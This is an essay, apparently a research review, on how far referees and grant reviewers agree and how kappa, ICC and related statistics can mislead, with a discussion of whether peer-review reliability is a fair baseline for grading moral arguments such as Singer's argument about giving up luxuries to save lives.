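Reliability was significantly higher in the humanities than in each of the other four fields, but did not differ significantly between the humanities and a sixth field, the technical sciences. The average of the reviews each proposal received had a reliability of 0.55 in the humanities and 0.38 in the biosciences. Mutz and colleagues therefore recommended that the fund consider using three or four reviewers in fields like the biosciences.

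The social sciences are near the bottom of the table and the humanities are at the top, so the Australian figure, which combines them, may hide a real difference.

As with the weighing scales, reliability depends on how much the proposals vary as well as how closely the reviewers agree, so high reliability in the humanities does not mean that reviewers gave similar scores. Mutz and colleagues fitted a model that separates these two influences while adjusting for factors such as the size of the grant. The table below shows its results converted into standard deviations, in points on the 100-point scale. The reliabilities differ slightly from those above because of the adjustments.

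| Field | Spread between proposals | Spread of one reviewer's errors | Single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 9.0 | 12.5 | 0.34 |
| Social sciences | 8.4 | 15.6 | 0.23 |
| Natural sciences | 6.0 | 11.6 | 0.21 |
| Biosciences | 5.3 | 12.7 | 0.15 |

Reviewers in the humanities made slightly larger errors, measured from the panel consensus, than reviewers in the natural sciences. The humanities scores were more reliable because the humanities proposals differed more from one another. If those proposals had differed only as much as the natural science proposals, with the same reviewer errors, the reliability would have been about 0.18, a little below the natural sciences' 0.21.

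Mutz and colleagues interpret the wide spread between humanities proposals as differences in quality. This is the natural interpretation, but reviewers' shared taste for certain topics or methods would produce the same spread.

The social sciences come closest to the popular picture of a field without common standards. Their proposals varied nearly as much as those in the humanities, but individual reviewers' errors were much larger. Mutz and colleagues suggest that the fund could look into making the criteria more precise or choosing reviewers who share the applicant's research paradigm. Choosing reviewers this way would probably raise agreement, but partly by excluding people who might object to the paradigm itself.

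### Why Norway seems to contradict Austria

According to Hesselberg and colleagues, the Austrian study found the least disagreement in the humanities. They predicted that reviewers would also disagree less about humanities applications in Norway than about those in technology, medicine or the natural sciences. Instead, disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences.

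The prediction was based on confusing reliability with agreement. Mutz and colleagues had found that reliability was highest in the humanities, but not that the gaps between reviewers were smallest there. Hesselberg and colleagues measured the gaps, and they suggest that the change of measure partly explains the different result. The Austrian model supports this explanation, because one reviewer's estimated errors were about 8% larger in the humanities than in the natural sciences. Reviewers in both countries therefore differed more about humanities proposals than about natural science proposals.

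The Norwegian gap is also small on the seven-point scale, though it is about 13% of the average disagreement. Reviewers in the humanities were on average 0.072 points further from an application's mean score than reviewers in mathematics and the natural sciences. Most of this gap comes from unusually close agreement in mathematics and the natural sciences. Average disagreement in the humanities was less than 0.03 points higher than in the social sciences, technology or medicine.

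Nearly all of the variation between fields comes from one funder, the Research Council of Norway, because the other three only fund work in medicine and health. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore warn that the result reflects how the council's humanities panels operate rather than the humanities in general. They also report reliability by funder but not by field, so the paper doesn't show whether Norwegian humanities applications varied enough to make up for the larger gaps, as Austrian ones did.

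### Philosophers on mixed panels

Funders often ask a panel from several disciplines to choose between proposals in all of them. For her 2009 book *How Professors Think*, the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members and chairs of such panels, and the programme officers who run the competitions. Lee and Schunn summarise her findings about philosophy.

Programme officers warned panellists to stay "open-minded" about philosophy proposals, and Lamont saw no plea so close to affirmative action for any other discipline. Several panellists thought philosophers were isolated from other humanists, failed to explain why their work mattered, or increasingly produced irrelevant and self-indulgent work. Some said non-philosophers had trouble evaluating philosophy and that philosophers often considered them unqualified to try.

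This evidence concerns how other academics see philosophy. Only two of the panellists interviewed were philosophers, so it is weak evidence of whether philosophers agree with one another. It does suggest that a panel's make-up affects agreement. Lamont found that panellists attached different meanings to criteria such as originality, and traced the differences to their disciplines, subfields and personal views. A philosopher, a doctor and a lawyer grading the same moral arguments for "rigour" may therefore agree less than three philosophers would, even with identical instructions. A baseline from one discipline would then be too demanding for the mixed group.

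### Do humanists agree less?

The grant studies only weakly support the common belief. In Austria and Norway, reviewers' scores are somewhat further apart for humanities proposals than for natural science proposals. But ranking proposals requires reliable scores, and in Austria reliability was higher in the humanities than in most fields. The Austrian figure of 0.32 is also well within the range of 0.2 to 0.4 typical of single reviewers elsewhere. In Australia, reliability for the humanities and social sciences combined was about the same as for science.

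It is less clear how far this applies to philosophy papers. Grant reviewers assess planned work and can judge it partly on feasibility, while referees of a philosophy paper assess a finished argument. This might make the referees' task easier, because they have less to predict, or harder, because there is more to dispute. The grant studies also group philosophy with the other humanities, so high agreement among historians, for instance, could hide low agreement among philosophers.

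Even less is known about reviewer agreement in ethics, because none of these studies reports a coefficient for ethics papers. None of the 25 journals that Lee and Schunn contacted specialises in ethics, their conference papers were about cognitive science, and none of the funders' figures separates moral philosophy from the rest.

Referees in ethics could agree either less or more than referees in the rest of the humanities. They might mark down arguments for conclusions they reject, as Paul may have done with the argument about hospital fines. Two referees with opposed moral views would then agree less than two historians. Referees who share an outlook could instead agree more than the field as a whole does, which is a real possibility if Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, are right that philosophy's peer review has been partisan.

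## Can the usual statistics make agreement look worse than it is?

Kappa and the ICC depend on the texts as well as on the graders. The same graders can get a lower kappa when most texts receive the same verdict, or a lower ICC when the texts are of similar quality.

### Kappa and the mix of verdicts

Referees A and B from the first section each accepted 20 of 100 papers and agreed on 74, which gave a kappa of 0.19. If they had each accepted 50 papers and still agreed on 74, chance would produce 50% agreement instead of 68%, and kappa would be (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48.

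Most of this difference is real, even though it looks unfair to the first pair. Agreement of 74% is much harder to reach when referees accept half of the papers. Suppose each referee privately scores every paper, the scores follow a bell curve, and the referee accepts papers that score above a threshold. To reach 74% agreement, the two referees' scores would have to correlate at about 0.34 in the first case and 0.68 in the second.

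The distortion is easier to see when the referees stay the same and only the bar moves. If their scores correlate at 0.3, the results are:

| Share of papers each referee accepts | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 91% | 0.10 |

The referees judge the papers equally well in all three rows, but at the strictest journal their percent agreement is highest and their kappa is lowest.

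### A medical journal with 74% agreement

Baethge, Franklin and Mertens (2013), in *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, analysed 554 reviews of 206 manuscripts at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*. They counted "accept after revision" as acceptance and compared every pair of reviews of the same manuscript:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
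|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 362 | 64 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 72 | 31 |

This case is nearly the same as that of referees A and B, except that the reviewers rejected about 20% of manuscripts instead of accepting 20%. They agreed in 74.3% of pairs, but kappa was 0.16.

Baethge and colleagues consider this kappa misleadingly low. They prefer the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If P is the average share of acceptances, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2P(1 − P), which cannot exceed 50%. Here P is 0.81, so chance agreement is 30% instead of kappa's 70%, and AC1 is 0.63. On this basis they call the agreement "substantial" and dispute the common view that journal reviewing is unreliable.

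AC1 is much too high here. Two reviewers who each accepted 81% of manuscripts at random would agree about 70% of the time, which gives an AC1 of about 0.56 and a kappa of zero.

The paper's separate figures for acceptance and rejection have a similar problem. A second reviewer agreed with a recommendation to accept 84% of the time and with a recommendation to reject 31% of the time. Random reviewers would have agreed 81% and 19% of the time.

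Percent agreement is still useful to an editor who wants to know how often two reports will conflict, but it is a poor guide to whether the reports distinguish good manuscripts from bad ones. Journals can rank differently on these two questions. Baethge and colleagues recalculated the results for Rothwell and Martyn's Journal B, again merging acceptance with revision, and got 71% agreement, a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.46. The German journal has higher percent agreement and AC1, but its kappa is less than half of Journal B's. Reviewers at Journal B recommended rejection more often, so they would have agreed less often by chance.

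### Do mathematicians agree about proofs?

Many mathematicians believe that experts who take enough time will always agree on whether a proof is correct. In 2022 the mathematician Benedikt Löwe argued that the kappa between referees of mathematics papers cannot confirm or refute this belief, because a referee's verdict combines a check for errors with a judgement of taste.

Löwe's model has three quantities: the share of papers with a fatal flaw, the chance that a referee detects it, and the chance that a referee accepts a paper in which they have found none. Suppose 20 papers in 100 have a fatal flaw and both referees always detect it, so both reject those 20. Each referee independently accepts half of the other 80 according to taste, so they agree on 40 of them, for 60 agreements in total. Each accepts 40 papers overall, so chance would produce 52 agreements, and kappa is 8/48, or 0.17.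 That equals the average for journal refereeing in the 2010 meta-analysis, even though these referees never disagree about correctness.

If they accepted every sound paper, kappa would be 1. If they accepted 90% of sound papers, it would already be down to 0.64.

Löwe also considers referees who share tastes, for whom kappa is even less informative about proofs. If two referees each accept half of the sound papers but agree on 80% of them, kappa is 0.67 when they detect every flaw and 0.60 when they detect none. Geist and colleagues reported in 2010 that kappa was considerably higher at conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science than in clinical neuroscience. Löwe suggests shared taste as one possible explanation.

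A single grade for a moral argument can hide agreement in the same way. Ruth and Paul noticed the same gap in the argument about hospital fines, but their grades were three points apart. Anyone who wants to know whether philosophers agree about an argument's logic has to ask about it separately.

### When all the texts are good

Range restriction affects the ICC more directly. Suppose the quality of a set of papers has a variance of 1 and graders' errors also have a variance of 1. The ICC is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. An editor then removes the weak papers, and the variance in quality falls to 0.25. The ICC falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, although the graders' scores for the same paper are as close as before. The number of graders needed for a panel reliability of 0.75 rises from three to twelve.

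The best-known dispute about this concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement about the applications' quality, with an estimated single-rater ICC of 0 (confidence interval 0 to 0.14).

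Reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a score, though each reviewer converted them consistently, according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison news article about the study.

The NIH had funded all 25 applications, some after a revision. The university's headline is therefore more accurate than the broader conclusion other writers have drawn from the study, that peer review is completely arbitrary.

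Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied with data that included unsuccessful applications. They had 72 applications to a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) and a random sample of 2,076 applications to the NIH. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 for the AIBS and 0.34 for the NIH. For the average of three reviewers' scores, it was 0.64 and 0.61. They then repeated the calculation with only the applications that had the best average scores. The reliability estimate fell to zero once they kept less than about 70% of the applications.

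The first result is strong evidence that NIH reviewers can tell applications apart across the full range. The second exaggerates the effect of range restriction, because Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to select the applications and to measure reliability. Keeping only applications with high averages removes much of the variation between averages, but the reviewers' disagreements about each application remain. If scores follow a bell curve and single-rater reliability is 0.34, this method estimates a reliability of zero for the top-scoring half of applications, while new reviewers scoring that half would have a reliability of about 0.24.

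Pier and colleagues did use new reviewers, so their result should be compared with what range restriction alone would produce. Erosheva and colleagues place the 25 applications in roughly the top 18%. On the same bell-curve assumptions, single-rater reliability would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21 if the NIH had chosen that top 18% using the average of three ordinary reviews, and to about 0.10 if it had chosen perfectly. Only the second figure is inside the confidence interval, so the finding of no agreement is easiest to explain if the NIH's original selection was very good.

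Erosheva and colleagues also point out that with two or three reviewers per application, the standard method can estimate reliability as exactly zero when the true value is higher. Pier and colleagues had 83 ratings of 25 applications. With a sample that small, the method would give an estimate of zero about one time in five if the true reliability were 0.10.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) covered a wider range of applications and had many more reviews. In the study, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals. Half of these had succeeded only after revision, and the reviewers saw the original versions. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, so small panels were not a problem. Even so, the estimated reliability of a three-reviewer average was only 0.2, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.08.

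The range of quality was still narrower than in the full pool, since the NIH eventually funded every project. But for range restriction to explain the whole drop in agreement from 0.34 to 0.08, the variance in quality among these proposals would have to be about a sixth of that in the full pool. That seems unlikely, since half of them were turned down at first. Reviewers may also have made larger errors because no money was at stake.

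Later summaries can make the full-range figures look like a bigger improvement than they are. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) contrasts ICCs of 0.00 to 0.50 from seven earlier studies with "better" ones of 0.61 and 0.64. These two are Erosheva and colleagues' figures for the average of three reviewers. Their single-rater figures, 0.34 and 0.37, are within the usual range of 0.2 to 0.4, though near the top. The three-reviewer figures are also no higher than the best earlier result, since Cicchetti's analysis of NSF proposals, which also covered the full range, gave panel reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.68.

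### Disagreement in scale points

The average deviation index avoids some of these problems by leaving out the differences between texts. It is the average distance between each grader's score and the mean score for the same text. Ruth's 7 and Paul's 4 average 5.5, so each is 1.5 points away and the index is 1.5. An index of zero means perfect agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues chose it as their main measure partly because its units are points on the funders' own scale.

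Two of their four funders show how differently the index and the ICC can behave:

| Funder | Average deviation | Standard deviation of all scores | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.26 |

The Kavli Trust's reviewers differed from each other by almost twice as much as Foundation Dam's, yet their scores were more reliable because the trust's applications received much more varied scores. If Foundation Dam's reviewers had made errors of their usual size on applications as varied as the Kavli Trust's, their ICC would have been about 0.55.

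The index can also make agreement look better than it is. Graders who give everything a 6 or a 7 will have a low average deviation even if they assign those scores at random. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, a study of European research grants, reports very high agreement between reviewers and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. The index also tends to be lower for small panels, because each grader's score pulls the average towards itself. With errors of the same size, two graders will have an average deviation about 18% lower than four graders will.

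Measuring agreement by the distance between scores can also lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it by verdicts. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best, even though their scores were further apart for the poorer ones. Scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 as unfundable, so two reviewers could differ by two points over a weak application and still both reject it.

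The average deviation is therefore most useful when the score itself has consequences, as with a pass mark, or when the texts are so alike that the ICC would be low for any graders. A study that uses scores to rank texts also needs the ICC. If a study reports both, along with the spread of the scores, readers can see whether a low ICC comes from careless graders or from similar texts.

### Using a baseline on new material

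A coefficient from peer review is a fair baseline for grading moral arguments only if the arguments vary in quality about as much as the papers did and the verdicts are similarly mixed. In the first section's example, the arguments had a variance of 3, the graders' errors had a variance of 7, and the ICC was 0.3. If the same philosophers graded a set of uniformly competent arguments with a variance of 1, their ICC would be about 0.13. A researcher could raise the ICC to 0.5, and so make the graders look better, by adding enough terrible arguments to bring the variance to 7.

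Kappa has an equivalent problem with yes-or-no rubrics. Graders who judge two criteria equally well will have a lower kappa on one that 95% of responses meet than on one that half of them meet.

One way to correct for this is to combine the error variance from one study with the spread of quality in another. Erosheva and colleagues warn that such corrections assume errors of the same size at every level of quality, which is probably false in peer review. Schmaling and Gallo found support for this warning when they asked experienced reviewers to score short summaries of invented grant proposals from 1 to 9. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.93 for a proposal with no weaknesses and 1.35 for one with a risky method and a risky investigator, so the variance roughly doubled. A correction can give a rough estimate, but a dependable baseline requires several experts to grade a sample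 of the arguments in question.

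## When reviewers disagree, is one of them mistaken?

Reliability coefficients count every difference between graders as error, whatever the reason for it. To see why that matters, take a short version of an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in 1972:

> People who can save a life by giving up their luxuries ought to do it. We ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything nearly as important, and no luxury is nearly as important as a life.

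Ruth gives this argument 8 out of 10 because the principle is plausible and the conclusion seems to follow. Paul gives it 4. He thinks the principle is far too demanding, and he has also found a mistake in the reasoning. No single luxury is nearly as important as a life, but giving up all of them for good might be a great sacrifice. Ruth missed this, and when Paul points it out, she agrees and lowers her score to 7. But she still accepts the principle and he still rejects it, so the gap between their scores narrows only from 4 points to 3.

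Ruth was plainly mistaken about the slip. It is much harder to say which of them is mistaken about the principle, since moral philosophers have argued about it for more than fifty years.

### One quality, measured with error

Psychometrics is the study of psychological measurement, such as intelligence testing. Researchers who apply it to peer review assume that a paper has a single underlying quality and that each reviewer's score is an attempt to measure it. On that assumption, if two scores differ, at least one must be wrong.

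Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond, in *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications*, judged the Australian Research Council's reviews by the usual psychometric criteria in 2008. According to Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, they suggest that the reliability of expert reviewers should be about 0.8, or even 0.9. Carole Lee, who also co-wrote the survey of philosophy editors, compares the single-rater reliability of grant reviewers with typical figures for other assessments:

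| Assessment | Single-rater reliability |
|---|---|
| Intelligence tests | above 0.9 |
| Personality tests | above 0.7 |
| Essay marking | about 0.6 |
| Grant review | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Rorschach inkblot test | about 0.2 |

Psychometricians would not use a test this unreliable, because it cannot be measuring what it is supposed to measure. They would try to improve it. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2006) did so in *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants*. Their "reader system" had a reliability of 0.643 for research projects, compared with 0.475 for traditional review.

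A panel can reach a reliability of 0.8, but a single reviewer falls far short of it. If single-rater reliability is 0.3, the average of ten reviewers has a reliability of 0.81. Lee blurs the difference between individual and average reliability when she places an Australian figure of 0.47 between essay marking and inkblots, because the 0.47 is for the average of about four reviewers and her essay figure is for one marker.

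On the psychometric view, Singer's argument has a true score, perhaps 6, and Ruth and Paul each missed it by two points. This describes Ruth's oversight well, but for the rest of their disagreement it assumes that there is a correct score to miss, which is the question at issue. As Lee points out, the measurement itself imposes a single dimension of quality, because reviewers have to put their whole opinion on one scale or choose a verdict that researchers convert into a number.

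### Experts who look for different things

Lee replies that an editor may want one reviewer for the theory and another for the statistics. If the theory is good and the statistics are bad, the two should give different scores, and both can be right. Similarly, an economist who studies aid might give Singer's argument a low score because the writer offers no evidence that ordinary donors can save lives, while a logician gives it a high score for its structure. The Norwegian funders' specialist reviewers, who disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, may be an example of this.

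But reviewers who assess the same aspect of a paper also disagree, even though editors largely agree about what makes a paper good. Lee cites a survey of 73 editors of top journals, who agreed most about the importance of significance, soundness and novelty. Journals also tell referees what to look for. In its *Instructions for Referees*, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* asks whether a paper is interesting, original, important, highly competent and sufficiently scholarly.

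Lee argues that such criteria do not determine how they should be applied. She takes this point from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who observed that two scientists who both value accuracy can still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because they differ about which phenomena a theory most needs to get right. Fields also interpret novelty differently. Medical journals tend to favour trials in which a new treatment beats the standard one, whereas journals in the social and behavioural sciences prefer new effects to replications.

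Experts in one discipline can differ like this too. In 1972, one referee could have called Singer's argument original because it reaches a radical conclusion from a modest-looking principle, while another could have called it unoriginal because utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, had long held similar views.

If reviewers do apply criteria differently, they should comment on different features of a paper. Lee cites a 1990 study by Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg that found this. They analysed more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to journals of the American Psychological Association. Two reviewers of the same manuscript mostly wrote about different things, and they rarely made the same critical point or contradicted each other.

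This is weaker evidence for Lee's explanation than it looks. Suppose a manuscript has 20 weaknesses that any expert would acknowledge, and each of two reviewers mentions four at random. Their reports will have nothing in common 38% of the time, even though the reviewers have identical standards. Fiske and Fogg's result could therefore mean that reviewers have different priorities, or that each notices only a few of the problems.

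Lee argues that during a scientific revolution, experts in rival camps can reasonably disagree because the evidence is mixed. In ordinary periods, she considers it an open question how much of the disagreement is reasonable and how much is arbitrary. She does not claim that peer review works as it should.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is weak evidence that reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken. When the two committees disagreed about a paper, few of the senior reviewers who then read the other committee's reviews decided that the other committee had been right, though people are often slow to admit a mistake.

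### Reasonable reviewers and unlucky authors

Even if every reviewer is reasonable, the outcome depends on who reviews the paper. With a pass mark of 6, Singer's argument passes if Ruth grades it and fails if Paul does. The writer has no more control over this than if the two had scored at random.

Lee suggests that disciplines can reduce the damage from unlucky rejections by how they organise publication. Astrophysics has very few prestigious journals, so one rejection could bury an important paper, but those journals accept 75–90% of submissions. Philosophy journals reject most submissions, but the field has many good journals, so an author can try again. If one referee in five would accept a paper, and each journal uses one referee, the paper has a 67% chance of being accepted by at least one of five journals. By contrast, an argument in a grading study usually gets only one set of graders.

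Lee also considers a compromise in which psychometricians let reviewers differ and require only that editors agree about what to do with the reviews. She found little or no research on whether editors agree, and expects them to interpret the criteria differently too. *How to Read Rejection*, from the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, does report "a very high level of agreement" among the journal's editors in their initial screening. But screening mostly removes papers that are clearly unsuitable, which is easier than choosing among good ones.

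### Mistakes that only one reviewer catches

In *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness*, Brad Wray (2025) defends peer review in a different way, arguing that critics have put too much emphasis on agreement between referees and that peer review is effective at finding mistakes.

Agreement between referees can be low even when every mistake they report is real. Suppose half of all papers contain a certain kind of mistake, and each referee independently finds it 40% of the time and never reports it falsely. Two referees will have a kappa of only 0.25, but between them they will find 64% of the mistakes. Four referees will find 87%.

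In *Reply to the Reviewers*, a satirical letter to two referees, the philosopher Tom Kaspers (2025) describes one referee catching a glaring inconsistency in the manuscript that the other referee and the author had both missed.

How well referees find mistakes has to be tested separately from whether they agree. Lee mentions studies in which medical journals' reviewers failed to catch basic statistical errors. Editors also use reviews to choose between papers with no obvious mistakes, and finding errors does not help much with that.

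Wray's defence does not require disagreement to be reasonable. In the calculation above, every disagreement happens because one referee missed something. But averaging is a poor way to correct this kind of error. If nine graders overlook a fatal flaw and the tenth finds it, the average will barely move. It would be better to show the flaw to the other nine and let them score the argument again.

### How charitably to read

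In 2023 the philosopher Neil Levy argued that a reader's attitude properly affects how good an argument seems. Every argument has gaps. A reader who trusts the author may assume they can be filled, while a more suspicious reader treats them as fatal flaws. Levy calls this trust intellectual charity and thinks a small difference in it can decide whether a referee recommends rejection or revision.

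He thinks it is rational to read some texts more charitably than others. Readers have limited time, and an author's record or a journal's acceptance of a paper is evidence that the difficult passages are worth the effort. He uses this to help explain why journals sometimes reject papers that later become classics. Unlike later readers, the referees could not know how other philosophers would receive the paper.

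Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Neil Levy's Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, distinguishes two versions of the argument. Publication and later praise might be evidence that a paper was good all along, or they might make it better. In both cases Habgood-Coote sees a risk of a "Matthew effect", in which papers that already have credibility gain more.

Two graders can reasonably read the slip about luxuries differently if only one of them recognises the argument as Singer's. That grader may remember how he and others have answered objections, and read the slip as loose wording, while a grader who takes the argument for a student's work may read it as a real confusion.

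But Levy's argument does much less to justify disagreement between graders who see the same anonymous text and know equally little about its author. Any difference in how charitably they read it must come from something else, such as background knowledge, taste or mood. Levy accepts that passing moods affect reviewers' verdicts, but a bad mood is not a reason to think an argument is worse.

### Judging an argument by whether one agrees with it

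Kaspers thinks taste has too much influence on referees. He argues that scientists can test a theory against a shared body of evidence, but philosophers have very little shared evidence. A referee who asks whether a philosophical theory is true therefore often ends up asking whether they agree with it, which may depend on their intellectual tastes.

Singer's argument shows how hard this is to avoid. Suppose the writer repairs the slip by replacing "no luxury" with "no amount of luxury". The conclusion now follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Philosophers call an argument sound if its conclusion follows and its premises are true. Paul cannot call the repaired argument sound without accepting that people ought to give up their luxuries to save lives. So if the rubric includes soundness, his grade will depend on his moral opinion.

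Kaspers would replace the question of truth with four others, listed in Daily Nous' *Peer Review, Intellectual Tastes, and Some Fun* (2025). Is the paper clear and correct, for instance in describing other philosophers' views? Is it internally coherent? Does it address well-known questions in the field? Are its answers likely to be "productively original" for enough readers? Ruth and Paul could probably agree that Singer's argument does well on all four.

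One commenter objected that none of these questions is about whether the argument is sound or plausible, and that coherence is much too weak a test. Another replied with the example of David Lewis, who argued that all possible worlds are as real as our own. Hardly any referee believes this, but it would be ludicrous to reject Lewis's work for that reason.

The objection still has some force. A writer could argue clearly, coherently and originally from the premise that only left-handed people's suffering matters. A grader should be able to mark that argument down without having to mark down every argument whose premise they reject.

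In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing*, Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, complains that referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, judgments of whether an argument succeeds. He suggests some questions that could help. Referees would still ask how cogent the argument is, but also whether most other experts would share their verdict, and whether a reasonable, well-informed, undecided reader would be likely to change their mind. Tim Crane had already argued that philosophers need to improve how they criticise one another, in an article discussed in Daily Nous' *An Objection Does Not A Rejection Make* (2018).

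Chappell admits it is hard to know how often referees reject papers merely because they can think of objections. Comments on his proposal suggest that referees' habits differ widely. One referee said they had rejected virtually all of the dozens of papers they had reviewed, but never because they disagreed with the conclusion. Kenny Easwaran recommended rejection in only 6 of 31 reports in 2023. Editors may have sent Easwaran better papers, so the two might agree if they reviewed the same paper.

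Another commenter, Sydney Penner, suggested that referees give objections more weight because they are more confident about them. Referees can often find a flaw without knowing much beyond the paper itself, but they need to know the field to judge the paper's originality.

Chappell's question about other experts gives Paul a reason to penalise Singer's argument less than the one about left-handed people. Paul would expect many experts to accept Singer's principle but nearly all to reject the premise about left-handed people.

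Using that prediction as the score would be risky, however. If graders all reported what they expected other experts to think, their scores could agree closely even if their own opinions differed as much as before. They would also have no way to record that the majority was wrong. Asking graders for both their own verdict and the prediction avoids this problem.

### Reviewers who agree because they belong to the same school

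Editors can also produce agreement by choosing reviewers who think alike. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* describes how the journal *Mind* changed after the philosopher G. E. Moore became its editor in 1921. Moore's work opposed British idealism, which holds that reality is ultimately mind-like and was still a productive school at the time. *Mind* published papers from many schools until 1925, but from 1926 until at least 1940 it published only three full-length papers in favour of one main form of idealism and none in favour of the other.

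Moore decided almost alone which papers to accept, so there were no disagreements between referees to measure. Katzav and Vaesen argue that leading philosophy journals are still partisan because they favour a style of adversarial argument that starts from premises mainstream philosophers find plausible. Referees chosen because they share an editor's commitments can be expected to reach the same verdicts as the editor.

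A commenter on Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* suggested that Moore may have rejected idealist papers because they were obscure or badly argued. The sudden change in 1926 and the idealists' continued success in other British journals make a change of policy likely, but don't show that the rejected papers were good.

Katzav and Vaesen also go further than their evidence requires. They want journals to treat all available and proposed standards as equal because philosophers have not established that any approach is reliable. Another commenter asked whether that would include an arbitrary rule, such as publishing any paper that mentions the actor John Stamos.

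Graders may agree because they share a moral theory. A panel of utilitarians might all give Singer's argument 8 or 9, and a panel of libertarians who recognise no duty to give away one's property might all give it 3 or 4. If each panel agreed this closely on every argument, both could have excellent reliability, and no one could tell from either panel's figures that the other existed. Recruiting graders from a single school of moral thought may be the easiest way to reach a reliability of 0.8.

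### What an average hides

Suppose ten philosophers grade two arguments. They all give the first one a 6. Five of them give the second one a 9, and the other five give it a 3. Both arguments average 6, but none of the philosophers gave the second one a 6.

If reviewers give 9s and 3s because of haste or mood, the average is the best estimate available and the spread can be ignored. But if they have thought carefully and disagree about a moral principle, the spread is a finding about the argument, and averaging the scores discards it.

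Considered disagreement also limits how high reliability can go. In the first section's example, the variance between texts was 3 and the error variance was 7, for an ICC of 0.3. Suppose 4 of those 7 points come from considered disagreement and 3 from mistakes and chance. Eliminating all the mistakes and chance would raise the ICC only to 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43. Training could not raise the graders' single-rater reliability to 0.8 unless it also changed their moral or philosophical views.

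Nobody knows the real proportions, because most studies of peer review, including the Norwegian one, collect only one score from each reviewer for each text. Researchers could learn more by asking graders to score the same argument again some weeks later, and then once more after reading the other graders' reasons. Differences due to mood should change between the first two scores, and many oversights should disappear by the third score. Some of the remaining disagreement may still come from stubbornness or prejudice, so the researchers would also have to read the graders' reasons.

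## Is refereeing a paper a fair comparison for grading a moral argument?

Referees and graders of moral arguments both judge someone else's reasoning, but in different circumstances. Most of the differences should make graders agree more than referees do, though some could make them agree less.

### How the two tasks differ

The argument about hospital fines is 31 words long, while a philosophy paper can run to 10,000. Referees of a long paper often notice different problems. A short argument has fewer problems to miss, so graders should agree more. But it also leaves more unsaid, and graders may fill in the gaps differently. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), a study of arguments from the internet, describes a post that one grader took literally and judged very weak, while another read it as ironic and thought it highly effective. Agreement is probably highest for arguments of about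 a page, which have room to spell out their premises but are short enough for a grader to check every step.

Grading a moral argument is also a narrower task than refereeing a paper. A referee has to decide whether a journal should publish the paper, so originality and importance count as well as reasoning. Leaving these out should raise agreement, but perhaps not by much. Lee lists single-rater reliabilities for separate criteria, and they are no higher than the usual figures for overall scores. The highest is 0.28. Reviewers for the Australian Research Council had a reliability of 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology, and reviewers in educational psychology had 0.23 for research design and 0.12 for significance.

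Explicit criteria should help more. Journals name their criteria but let referees decide how to apply and weigh them, while a rubric can settle much of this in advance. For *MoReBench* (2025), one expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed it. Zhu and Lazar had language models write rubrics for moral dilemmas. They asked for at least 20 criteria per rubric, weighted from −3 to 3, that didn't rely on any moral theory.

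Agreement can be almost perfect when the categories are clear enough. In *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview*, two judges placed medical students' answers to ethical and professional problems on a five-stage scale, and their average kappa was 0.95. A criterion such as "explains how the moral considerations interact" requires much more judgment from the grader.

Training should also raise agreement among graders. Journals seldom train their referees or tell them how their scores compare with other referees' scores, but a researcher can ask graders to score practice arguments and discuss the results before the actual grading starts.

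Differences in effort could affect the comparison in either direction. A referee may spend a day on a paper, while graders often spend only minutes on a short argument. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) spent 5 to 15 minutes on a typical rating of a short philosophical text. That is long enough to read the text several times, but checking still helped. When Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked her scores for a test set, their average distance from the group's final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. She could also see ratings by language models, but thought they added little to the checking itself. Graders who hurry through hundreds of arguments will probably agree less than referees who take their time.

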